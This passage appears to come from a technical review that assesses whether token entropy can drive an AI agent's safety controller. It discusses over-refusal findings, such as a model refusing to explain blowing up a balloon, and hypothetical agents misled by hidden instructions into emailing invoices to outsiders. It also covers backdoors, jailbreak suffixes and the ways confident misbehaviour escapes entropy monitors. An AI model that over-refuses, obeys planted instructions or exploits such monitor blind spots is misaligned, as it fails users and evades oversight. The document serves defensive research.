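Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, partly separated safe behaviour from the wording of refusals. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version, each safe response began with a standard refusal and then gave a reason, while in another it gave only the reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard refusals lowered the entropy of the first token, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded harmful.

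The two versions were about equally safe. On one set of harmful requests, both complied 2 per cent of the time. On another, the version with standard refusals complied 2 per cent of the time and the other 6 per cent. Across four sets of jailbreak prompts, the averages were 21 and 20 per cent. The versions differed much more on harmless requests. In two test sets, the version without standard refusals properly answered 71 and 60 per cent of them. The version with standard refusals properly answered only 39 and 41 per cent, and in one example refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

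Low entropy therefore went with a tendency to refuse, including when refusal was a mistake. Kim and Kim measured only the first token, and their models had far less safety training than commercial ones, so the result doesn't prove that wording explains the whole gap in *Safety Instincts*. But it shows that a model can be about as safe without concentrating its first-token probability so heavily.

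A standard opening also does not guarantee a firm decision. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded which prompts each of seven models refused when it always chose the most likely token, then sampled responses to those prompts at a temperature of 2. The models still refused 91.9 per cent of the time on average, but for 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer that did not refuse.

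More basically, the evidence doesn't include a comparison with harmless answers. "Sure" and "steps" also appear in recipes and repair instructions. If harmless answers have as much entropy as harmful ones, the signal detects only whether the model is refusing, and a controller based on it would raise the safety weight whenever the agent did what its user asked. A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless answers of similar length and format, then compare template refusals with refusals in the model's own words.

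### Low entropy as a training reward

The *Safety Instincts* researchers also used the gap to train models. In their method, a model writes four answers to each prompt, and the reward for an answer is its average entropy with the sign reversed:

$$r_i=-\bar H(o_i\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $o_i$ is one of the answers. The method then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the four entropies are 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2, the scores are about 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, without any labels for which answers are safe.

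With 15,000 unlabelled prompts, the method, which rewards low entropy, raised the share of jailbreak attempts the models resisted from 83–96 per cent to 99–100 per cent, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. Two control experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support a connection between entropy and resistance. Rewarding high entropy reduced resistance from 84.3 to 72.1 per cent, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2 per cent. Rewarding low perplexity worked nearly as well as rewarding low entropy, with 98.7 per cent resistance compared with 99.1 per cent.

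The reward favours confidence, though, so it makes the model safer only where its confident answers are refusals. The training prompts came from a safety dataset, and the models already resisted most attacks before training. If all four answers complied with a harmful request, training would reinforce the most confident one. Low entropy could also come from excessive caution. Mathematics scores rose early in training, then fell because the models became more conservative and sometimes refused harmless questions. The researchers stopped after 30 steps to limit this.

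### Entropy inside the model

The evidence from refusals concerns the model's answers, and a controller that waits for an answer may act too late. Entropy measured while the model *reads* a prompt could give an earlier sign of danger. Entropy can also be measured inside the model, before the final prediction.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to get the logits. The *logit lens* applies this matrix to an earlier layer instead:

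$$z_t^{(\ell)}=W_U h_t^{(\ell)},\qquad p_t^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(z_t^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The distribution $p_t^{(\ell)}$ is a rough estimate of what the model would predict if it skipped the layers after $\ell$, and the usual formula gives its entropy. The estimate is rough because training fits the matrix to the last layer's hidden states, and earlier layers may represent information differently.

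Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the lens to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. They calculated entropy at every token of harmful and harmless prompts, at eight layers per model. Some of their scores ignored the order of the values, such as the mean and the standard deviation. Others measured a trend. *Kendall's τ* compares every pair of positions:

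$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that rise}-\text{pairs that fall}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the entropies 4.0, 3.0, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.0, entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs and rises in one, so τ is −0.8. Reversing the order changes τ to +0.8 but leaves the mean at 2.7 and the variance at 1.16. A simpler trend score, *monotonicity*, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. In the original order, entropy falls in three of the four steps, so monotonicity for a falling trend is 0.75.

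Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the mean and variance carry little signal and that the trend carries much more, especially about two-thirds of the way through the layers. On one pair of datasets at that depth, τ had AUROCs of 0.793, 0.826 and 0.808 in the three models, while mean entropy ranged from 0.617 to 0.889. Their layer-by-layer results, averaged over six pairs of datasets, are less clear-cut:

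| Score | Layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Intermediate | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Monotonicity | Final | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.656 |
| Mean entropy | Intermediate | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Mean entropy | Final | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Standard deviation | Intermediate | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |
| Standard deviation | Final | 0.732 | 0.901 | 0.691 |

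The final layer matters most for the proposal because entropy there is output entropy. At that layer, the mean beat monotonicity in Llama and nearly matched it in the other two models. The standard deviation, which ranks prompts exactly as the variance would, did well in Qwen3 and moderately in the others. The headline conclusion is therefore too negative about output entropy. But the table may overstate performance, because its scores seem to use whichever direction worked better in each comparison. In the main results, which fix one direction per model, Gemma's final-layer monotonicity scores 0.567, compared with 0.656 in the table.

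That direction also differs between models. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma.

A harder test replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The AUROC of monotonicity at the intermediate layer dropped to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, which means the score ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones more often than not. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this to similar structure and phrasing. Prompt length might also contribute, and they leave comparisons with length and topic to future work.

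The researchers also examined only the prompts and didn't check whether the models would comply. They therefore counted a request that a model always refuses as harmful, just like one that it always fulfils, even though the two cases are very different for a controller.

### A running total of small rises

Some attacks add text to a request rather than rephrasing it. An automated search chooses this added text, or *suffix*, to make the model comply, and recent methods also keep it fluent, so that it doesn't stand out as gibberish. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, observed that such suffixes often cause a small but lasting rise in entropy as the model reads them. Their detector adapts the *cumulative sum*, a method from the 1950s for noticing a lasting shift in a noisy series. It works in four steps:

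1. Measure entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The median of these values, $\mu$, is the baseline. The median distance from $\mu$, multiplied by 1.4826, gives the usual spread, $\sigma$. (The multiplier makes $\sigma$ match the standard deviation when values are normally distributed.)
2. Standardise the entropy at each token of the user's message: $Z_t=(H_t-\mu)/\sigma$.
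3. Keep a running total that can't fall below zero: $W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$, starting from $W_0=0$. The constant $k$ sets how large a rise must be before it counts, and the main experiments use $k=0$.
4. Raise an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The token after the last zero is the estimated start of the suffix.

Suppose the baseline is 1.0 and the spread is 0.5. Four tokens with entropies of 0.5, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have standardised values of −1, 2, −1 and −1, so the running total is 0, 2, 1 and 0, and the single spike has no lasting effect. If the next five tokens all have an entropy of 1.5, each adds 1, and the total reaches 5. With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds at the fifth of these tokens and correctly places the start of the rise at the first.

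Unlike windowed variance, the running total keeps growing while entropy stays above the baseline, so the detector would continue to treat the folder-tidying agent as suspicious throughout its five undecided steps. But the detector responds only to rises in entropy, so the total would stay at zero if an agent misbehaved while its entropy was low.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them multilingual questions and half general instructions. They chose harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. As intended, the perplexity of the whole prompt distinguished the two groups only about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.51 across six open models.

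The cumulative-sum detector had AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.91. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best method based on perplexity in short windows. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6 per cent of the prompts that triggered an alarm were attacks, and in all of these attacks the alarm came within the suffix. Together with the F1 score of 0.82, this implies that the detector caught about 84 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm on about 22 per cent of harmless prompts.

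The improvement came mainly from keeping a running total. On LLaMA-2-7B, using the single highest value instead lowered the F1 score for entropy from 0.818 to 0.699, but replacing entropy with surprisal raised it to 0.874. This makes sense for a prompt, because surprisal depends on the words the attacker actually chose.

As with EDIS, length may account for some of the detector's success, because the researchers matched the prompts by perplexity rather than length. Consistent with this, setting $k$ to −0.5, which adds half a unit at every token regardless of its entropy, improved the F1 score on all six models, from 0.77 to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. A simple detector based on the number of tokens would show how much length contributes.

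The detector did worse on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the threshold without examples from one attack method and then tested on that method, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below that of windowed perplexity. Part of this drop is due to each test having fewer attacks. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, even the earlier hit and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of only 0.57.

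The experiments also cover only suffixes in the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave hidden instructions in retrieved documents and tool results to future work, although these are a major danger for an agent. An agent's context may contain source code, invoices and correspondence in several languages, whose entropy could differ from that of the system prompt. The running total could therefore rise during a harmless spreadsheet but stay at zero during a short, clear hidden instruction to forward it.

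*TERM* (2026) accumulates *attention entropy* while the model writes its answer. This signal measures how widely the model spreads its attention rather than its predictions. Harmless prompts also made it fluctuate and sometimes activated the defence. The method therefore uses the running value to set the strength of an intervention rather than to decide whether to refuse. The proposal would similarly use entropy to adjust a safety weight.

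### Confident and unsafe

Some unsafe behaviour has unusually low entropy. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour planted in a model during training and activated by a particular trigger in the prompt. According to *ConfGuard* (2025), a backdoored model tends to produce its planted output as an unbroken run of highly probable tokens. The defence counts consecutive tokens whose top probability exceeds a threshold, resets the count when a token falls below it, and stops generation if the run becomes too long. This method is almost the reverse of the cumulative-sum detector, and a controller that checked only for high entropy would miss these runs.

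An agent's harmful actions may also have low entropy because tool calls have a fixed format. Grotov and Malykh found that entropy falls sharply when an agent begins to write one. The harmful answers in *Safety Instincts* were mostly free text, which leaves many choices of wording. In this respect, a command that deletes a shared folder is more like a stock refusal than a harmful essay. The entropy gap might therefore disappear, or even reverse, when a model calls tools instead of writing free text, but none of these experiments tested that.

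Even if entropy reflected only the choice between refusing and complying, it would not rise steadily with danger. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) found that uncertainty can peak between firm refusal and firm compliance, then fall once the model complies. In the paper's tests, differences among sampled answers followed this pattern in several models, but token entropy generally kept rising.

Entropy can peak during an attack because a choice between complying and refusing has the highest entropy when both are equally likely. If the probability of complying is 2 per cent, the entropy is 0.098 nats. It rises to 0.693 at 50 per cent and returns to 0.098 at 98 per cent. An alarm set at 0.3 nats would sound only while the probability of complying was between about 9 and 91 per cent, so it would detect an attack that had half succeeded but stop once the attack had fully succeeded.

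Prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with are common enough to be worth monitoring. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that they made up between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, when the researchers varied the random seed and temperature. High entropy when the model decides whether to comply could identify these cases, and extra caution there might turn some unsafe compliance into refusals.

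Low entropy doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, skipping the prompts with little accumulated entropy avoided 42 per cent of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard. The share of attacks caught fell from 85 to 82 per cent, or by roughly 20 attacks. That loss may be acceptable given the saving, but these attacks were of the kind the detector was designed to notice.

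Under a safer rule, high entropy could raise the safety weight, but low entropy would never take it below its ordinary level or excuse an action from other checks. The ordinary level would then have to be high enough for an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing. The method that uses drops in entropy to time its safety reminders goes further and focuses on the moment the agent commits to an action. For the folder-tidying agent, that moment comes just before the delete command, when its entropy may be close to zero.

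## Turning the signal into a safety weight

A controller needs a rule for converting each entropy reading into a safety weight, and the weight must change what the agent does. The proposal does not specify this rule. The version below is among the simplest, and small examples show its main weaknesses.

### The weighting rule

The signal $x$ can be output entropy or its windowed variance. The controller *standardises* it by subtracting the baseline's mean $\mu$ and dividing by the baseline's standard deviation $s$, then converts the result into a weight:

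$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{s},\qquad w=w_{\min}+(w_{\max}-w_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(\gamma(z-z_0)\bigr)$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is therefore halfway between its minimum and maximum when $z=z_0$, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it change more steeply around that point. For each possible action $a$, the agent estimates a task value $V(a)$ and a safety cost $C(a)$, and it takes the action with the highest score:

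$$\text{score}(a)=(1-w)\,V(a)-w\,C(a)$$

Suppose the weight $w$ can range from 0.2 to 0.8, with $\gamma=2$ and $z_0=2$. The folder-tidying agent can delete a file (action A, value 1.0, penalty 0.8) or move it to a recoverable folder (action B, value 0.5, penalty 0.1). A scores $1-1.8w$ and B scores $0.5-0.6w$, so B scores higher when $w$ exceeds $0.5/1.2$, or about 0.417.

| $z$ | Weight | Score of A (delete) | Score of B (move) | Choice |
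|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 | 0.621 | 0.374 | A |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.337 | A |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.200 | B |
| 3 | 0.728 | −0.311 | 0.063 | B |

The agent switches actions at a $z$ of about 1.71. If the baseline has a mean of 0.3 nats and a standard deviation of 0.4, the ambiguous file's entropy of 1.4 gives a $z$ of 2.75. The weight is then 0.69, and the agent moves the file.

The maximum weight also has to be chosen carefully, because the agent stops working if it is too high. Doing nothing has a value and a cost of 0, so it scores 0. At a weight of 0.8, B still scores 0.02 and the agent keeps working, but at 0.9, B would score −0.04 and the agent would do nothing.

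Dividing the score by $1-w$ makes the weight easier to interpret and doesn't change which action scores highest. The agent then maximises $V-\lambda C$, where $\lambda=w/(1-w)$ is the amount of task value the agent would give up to avoid one unit of harm. As $w$ goes from its minimum to its maximum, $\lambda$ rises from 0.25 to 4.

*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) uses a gate of almost the same shape to decide how much of a training correction each token receives. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems that the model Qwen2.5-3B had solved, replaced one token of the solution with a random one and let the model continue. Final answers were less accurate when the replaced token came from the 5 per cent with the highest entropy than from the 5 per cent with the lowest, with 2,460 trials of each kind. This supports the idea that disturbances do more damage where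 entropy is high, although Yu and colleagues caution that a replacement also changes the context for everything after it. A random token is also a much cruder disturbance than a well-written hidden instruction.

### A confident agent keeps its ordinary weight

Suppose the manipulated but confident agent is following a hidden instruction to email the invoices to an outside address, and its entropy is 0.05 nats. Then $z$ is about −0.6 and the weight is 0.203. If sending the invoices has a value of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.8, while asking the user first has a value of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, sending scores higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.38 for asking.

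At this weight, the agent would prefer to ask only if the cost of sending exceeded 2. If the designer has put costs on a scale from 0 to 1, no harm can be severe enough to change the decision.

The agent's cost estimate may also be wrong. If the hidden instruction says the address belongs to the company's accountant, the agent might estimate the cost of sending at 0.05. Sending would then have a higher value and a lower cost than asking, so the agent would send at every weight.

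The rule works better for the uncertain poet. High entropy raises the weight, but if every candidate word has a cost of zero, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. So if the weight acts only through the scores, high entropy causes needless caution only when a cost estimate is also wrong. A controller that stops or asks the user when the weight is high can be needlessly cautious even if the cost estimates are right.

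### Weights driven by measured harm

Constrained reinforcement learning sets $\lambda$ from harm that has already occurred. The agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping its cost below a limit $d$. After each round, the algorithm updates the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, which plays the same role as the exchange rate above:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

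Here $J_C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.25, the limit is 0.1, $\eta$ is 1, and two runs each have a cost of 0.6. Then $\lambda$ rises to 0.75 and then to 1.25. In the deletion example, the agent switches from A to B when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.714, so it becomes cautious after the first bad run. Each harmless run after the second bad run lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1, and after six harmless runs the agent goes back to deleting files.

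This cycle is a known weakness. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update is *integral control*, which adds up past violations. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks late and the cost then falls too far below the limit. In one of their training runs, the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart. They added a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. These terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

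In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) update the multiplier using the average cost of the worst episodes in a sliding window of recent ones. If nine of ten episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1, the mean is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1, but the worst tenth averages 1. Their multiplier would therefore rise, where one based on the mean would stay the same. The algorithm also learns an estimate of future cost, but they deliberately leave it out of this update so that errors in the estimate can't weaken the penalty.

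The method had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 simulated control tasks. The same tests suggest that adding proportional and derivative terms does not guarantee that an algorithm stays within its cost limit. On two tasks with a limit of 25, one algorithm with these terms had costs of 4.6 and 12.4, while another had costs of 40.5 and 44.6.

Unlike entropy, a weight based on measured harm responds to confident failures. If someone discovers that the agent has been emailing invoices to a stranger, the multiplier rises however low the entropy was. But someone has to notice the harm, and the change comes too late for the first victim. These algorithms also learn mostly in simulation, where a crash does no damage, whereas an agent with a real shared folder can't safely make many mistakes while it learns. The weight could use both signals, with measured harm setting its minimum between runs and entropy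 raising it within a run.

### Fixed floors and hard limits

With any finite weight, enough task value can outweigh a given harm. If the agent estimates the value of deletion at 10 instead of 1, A scores 1.36 even at the maximum weight of 0.8, while B scores 0.02. An attacker who can't affect the weight could therefore try to exaggerate the benefits of the harmful action.

Several researchers avoid this by ranking objectives *lexicographically*, so that the agent compares actions on safety first and considers the task only to break ties. Such an agent prefers the slightest gain in safety to any gain in reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows how this kind of objective can follow from axioms about rational choice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks usefulness last of five objectives. It proves that, under its assumptions, the agent waits and preserves its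 off switch in cases where an agent that only maximised expected reward would not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a shutdown instruction priority over whatever task the agent is helping with.

Under strict priority, the folder-tidying agent would never move a file, because moving one has a cost of 0.1 and doing nothing has a cost of 0. A hard limit is more practical. The agent could exclude every action with a cost above 0.5 and score the rest, which would rule out deletion at every safety weight. For irreversible actions, the operator can enforce the limit outside the model by withholding permission to delete files permanently. The limit then holds even when entropy is low and the agent estimates the cost of deletion as zero.

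Another option is a fixed minimum weight. With a minimum of 0.42, the agent would choose B over A whatever its entropy, but it would get only half the task value at every such choice, including routine ones. Hard limits on a few irreversible actions are likely to lose less task value, since most steps in a run are reversible. Entropy could still adjust the weight for the remaining actions, where a mistake would matter less.

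### Systems that stop, reroute or calm the model

As Gamal Eldin emphasises, token entropy regulates nothing by itself, so its effect depends on what a designer connects to it. In an early, simple design from 2024, *Entrapix*, Kellogg modified Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, to stop generation when entropy and varentropy are both high. Control then returns to the surrounding program, which can search for information or ask the user a question. Kellogg wanted this for a note-taking app whose users write notes that they can't understand a few hours later.

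In Kellogg's demonstration, he asked Llama 3.1 how much energy the information in a bowling ball would need to escape a black hole. The model stopped just after the word "However,". Many continuations are possible after "However," in any text, so the stop might have had little to do with how confusing the question is. The varentropy condition would also miss an even choice between keeping and deleting a file, because such a choice has zero varentropy. Kellogg doesn't report how often the stops were useful.

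Ruffenach's controller has more options. Because the model has randomness in its hidden layers, the controller can run it several times on the same input. It then combines three measures: the entropy of the averaged prediction, the mutual information between runs, and how often the likeliest token changes. It divides them by 3.5, 0.5 and 0.35 respectively, caps each result at 1, and calculates

$$U=0.4\,e+0.4\,m+0.2\,f$$

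where $e$, $m$ and $f$ are the three scaled measures. If the likeliest token's probability is too low, the controller adds 0.1 to the score. In the final evaluation, it answered directly when $U$ was below 0.607, computed further up to 0.750, sought retrieval-style support up to 0.892 and abstained above that. An entropy of 2.8, mutual information of 0.2 and a change rate of 0.21 would give a $U$ of 0.60, just low enough for a direct answer.

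On 200 examples, the controller answered 180 and got 32 right, an overall accuracy of 16 per cent. The evaluation subtracted 0.02 for each unit of cost, and the average cost was 2.76, so the utility was 0.105. Always answering directly, at one unit of cost per example, would give the same utility with an accuracy of 12.5 per cent, and the same model reached 16.6 per cent on its validation data. Ruffenach presents the positive utility as a success, and some of the interventions did correct errors, but without a score for direct answers on the same 200 examples, it is unclear whether the controller helped.

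The controller in *Gubernaut* doesn't measure entropy, but its design shows what a controller with memory can do. A small language model rates the intensity $I$ of each message from 0 to 1 and its emotional tone $v$ from −1 to 1. Only hostile messages increase the controller's "arousal":

$$\text{arousal}\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\text{arousal}+g\,I\max(0,-v)-d\bigr)$$

where $g$ sets the response to hostility and $d$ is a constant decay. Suppose $g$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.1 (the developer keeps the real values secret). Four messages with an intensity of 0.8 and a tone of −0.5 each add 0.1 after decay, so arousal reaches 0.4, and four friendly messages bring it back to 0. A single message that is hostile enough triggers the restraining instruction at once.

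The evaluation used four models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, both to write replies and to judge how reactive the replies were. Replies were calmer with the controller in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. In sequences that moved from provocation to apology, Gemini's replies to the provocations averaged about 3.7 on a five-point reactivity scale without the controller and 1.0 with it. GPT-5.5's replies were already calm and hardly changed. OpenAI's interface also rejected the temperature limit for GPT-5.5, so only the instruction could have had an effect.

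No comparison used a permanent instruction to stay calm, so the results don't show that the changing internal state was necessary. Calm replies aren't necessarily safe, since an agent can leak invoices in a calm tone.

### A reminder when entropy falls

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* presents SafeRemind, a method that intervenes with reminders when entropy is low. Its designers sorted passages of models' written reasoning into four types and measured entropy just before each. Entropy averaged 1.296 nats before passages in which the model questioned the request, 1.451 before harmful passages, 1.482 before safe ones and 1.549 before neutral ones. Passages questioning the request were common in reasoning that led to safe answers and almost absent from reasoning that led to unsafe ones. Based on these patterns, the designers time reminders to drops in entropy, where the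 model seems to commit to a course.

SafeRemind calculates the entropy of the next token whenever the model ends a line of its reasoning. If the value is below 0.5 nats, the program inserts a ready-made phrase that asks whether the request is safe, at most once per answer. With DeepSeek-R1 7B, the share of safe answers rose from 45.0 to 90.5 per cent on one set of harmful requests and from 53.0 to 90.0 per cent on another. On the second set, the designers also tried reminders in fixed places:

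| Reminder | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always, in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always, in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always, in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning, when entropy is low | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The entropy trigger preserved more of the model's usefulness, but a permanent reminder in the reasoning made the model safer than the trigger did. The table therefore supports intervening selectively, but it doesn't show that low entropy is the best trigger. Showing that would require comparing it with reminders at random or high-entropy points. Average entropy was also nearly the same before harmful and safe passages, so entropy can at most indicate when to check the model's reasoning, not whether that reasoning is heading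 toward harm.

Even so, the results are a problem for the proposal, because a controller that responded only to high entropy would have kept the weight at its minimum at the points where SafeRemind intervened successfully. A designer could raise the weight for both unusually high and unusually low entropy, but agents routinely have low entropy when they write tool calls, so the controller would raise the weight much of the time. A check before every consequential tool call would cover the point where the agent commits to an action, without an entropy threshold.

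### Caution or search

Candia-Rivera's framework regulates *viability variables*, which describe how well the agent itself is functioning. The penalty for leaving their preferred ranges enters the reward directly:

$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\sum_i\rho_i\,\Phi(v_t^i)$$

Here $v_t^i$ is the $i$-th variable at time $t$, $\Phi$ is the penalty for leaving the preferred range and $\rho_i$ is the variable's importance. The variables can also control how randomly the agent acts:

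$$\pi(a\mid s_t,v_t)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(s_t,a)}{\tau(v_t)}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the expected value of an action and $\tau$ is a temperature. Candia-Rivera describes two opposite responses when viability deteriorates. *Conservative* regulation lowers $\tau$, so that the agent keeps to what it already considers best. *Active search* raises $\tau$, so that the agent explores, as a hungry animal might take risks to find food.

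Whether a lower temperature makes the agent more cautious depends on the values in $Q$. If $Q$ measures only task value, with 1.0 for deleting a file and 0.5 for moving it, the agent deletes the file 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Conservative regulation with a temperature of 0.1 raises this to 99 per cent, while active search with a temperature of 2 lowers it to 56 per cent. Conservative regulation is more destructive here because $Q$ leaves out the harm.

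The same applies to sampling temperature. In the toy vocabulary from the beginning, "ask" has a probability of 12 per cent at a temperature of 1 and less than one in a million at 0.1, so an agent that lowers its temperature to be careful practically stops asking questions.

The agent should avoid deleting the ambiguous file, but it should read the access log or ask the user. A single temperature can't produce this combination of caution and search, because it makes all actions more random or all of them less random. Treating actions that only gather information separately from actions that change something would work better.

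### When the response changes the reading

A controller that acts on an agent also changes the signal it measures. In the simplest case, it lowers the sampling temperature and then calculates entropy from the adjusted probabilities. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.96 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.09 at 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the first reading triggers the alarm and the controller lowers the temperature. The next reading falls below the threshold, so the controller restores the temperature, and the alarm returns. This cycle repeats indefinitely even if the model's logits never change.

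Calculating entropy from the original logits solves this problem, but temperature also affects which tokens enter the context, and the context shapes every later prediction. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied how this traps small models in repetition loops. At a temperature of 0.3, 68 per cent of texts by GPT-2 ended in a loop, compared with at most 6 per cent at 0.7. The loops also became harder to leave. The *barrier* of a loop is the smallest gap between the logit of a token that continues it and that of the strongest alternative. At low temperatures, the chance of escape in one cycle is roughly

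$$P(\text{escape})\approx e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $\Delta$ is the barrier and $T$ is the temperature. In GPT-2, the median barrier rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, this gives an escape chance of about 1 per cent in the sixth cycle and 0.07 per cent in the twentieth.

Farid then tried three remedies. Raising the temperature as soon as a loop began cut the share of looping texts from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. Going back to the start of the loop and sampling again left 91 per cent repetitive. A feedback controller that adjusted the temperature according to repetition and surprisal did no better than the best fixed temperature, at which 82 per cent of texts were coherent. All three changed the sampling but left the cause in the context. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online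 Temperature Sampling* (2026) proves performance guarantees for a controller that adjusts temperature during generation, but doesn't cover feedback from generated text.

Exact loops are mostly a problem of small, older models, but Farid found a related failure in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. It reached an answer on 61 per cent of 18 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.6 but only 28 per cent at 0.2, where it often went back over the same step until it ran out of tokens. An agent whose controller lowers the temperature for safety could get stuck in the same way. Its entropy might then fall, which the controller would treat as recovery. Raising the safety weight also doesn't remove a hidden instruction from the context. Removing the suspicious document or restarting from an earlier context would address the cause.

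Changing the temperature also affects safety behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety*, between 12 and 24 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and compliance across random seeds at a temperature of 1. At 0, only 5 to 12 per cent did, and some of those differences came from errors by the automatic judge. Lowering the temperature makes behaviour more consistent but not necessarily safer, because the model may consistently comply with a harmful request. Howard and colleagues found that as temperature rose, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5 to 47.3 per cent, while the share of coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 per cent. A monitor that relied on the low entropy of standard refusals would probably greatly overestimate the change in safety.

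Reminders can also raise entropy because they add text. In the *ToolSafe* experiment, entropy rose after a guard model inserted a warning. If every rise triggered another reminder, the controller could keep interrupting the agent in response to reminders it had inserted itself. SafeRemind avoids this by inserting at most one reminder. Raising the limit to four increased its share of safe answers from 90 to 97 per cent, but also increased refusals of harmless requests from 19.2 to 24.4 per cent.

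### Oscillation, hysteresis and needless caution

A simple model shows when a controller of this kind will oscillate. Let $D$ be the standardised entropy that the task would produce without intervention, and let $R$ be the amount by which the strongest intervention lowers the next reading:

$$z_{t+1}=D-R\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(\gamma(z_t-z_0)\bigr)$$

The sigmoid is steepest at $z_0$, where its slope is $\gamma/4$. The readings settle if $R\gamma/4$ is less than 1, so with $\gamma=2$ the intervention can safely lower the reading by up to 2 standard deviations. With $D=4$ and $R=4$, the first reading of 4 produces a weight of 0.79, which lowers the next reading to about 0.1. The weight then falls to 0.21, and the reading rises to almost 4. In the deletion example, the agent would alternate between moving files and deleting them, even though the task's uncertainty stayed the same. With $R=1$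 instead, the reading settles near 3.1 and the weight stays at about 0.74.

Rules that switch on or off at a threshold are especially prone to oscillation. *STARE* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, boosts updates that increase entropy only while average entropy is below a target. Entropy then stays near the target through what the paper calls "bounded oscillation". These swings may be acceptable across training steps, but an agent can delete a file during a single one.

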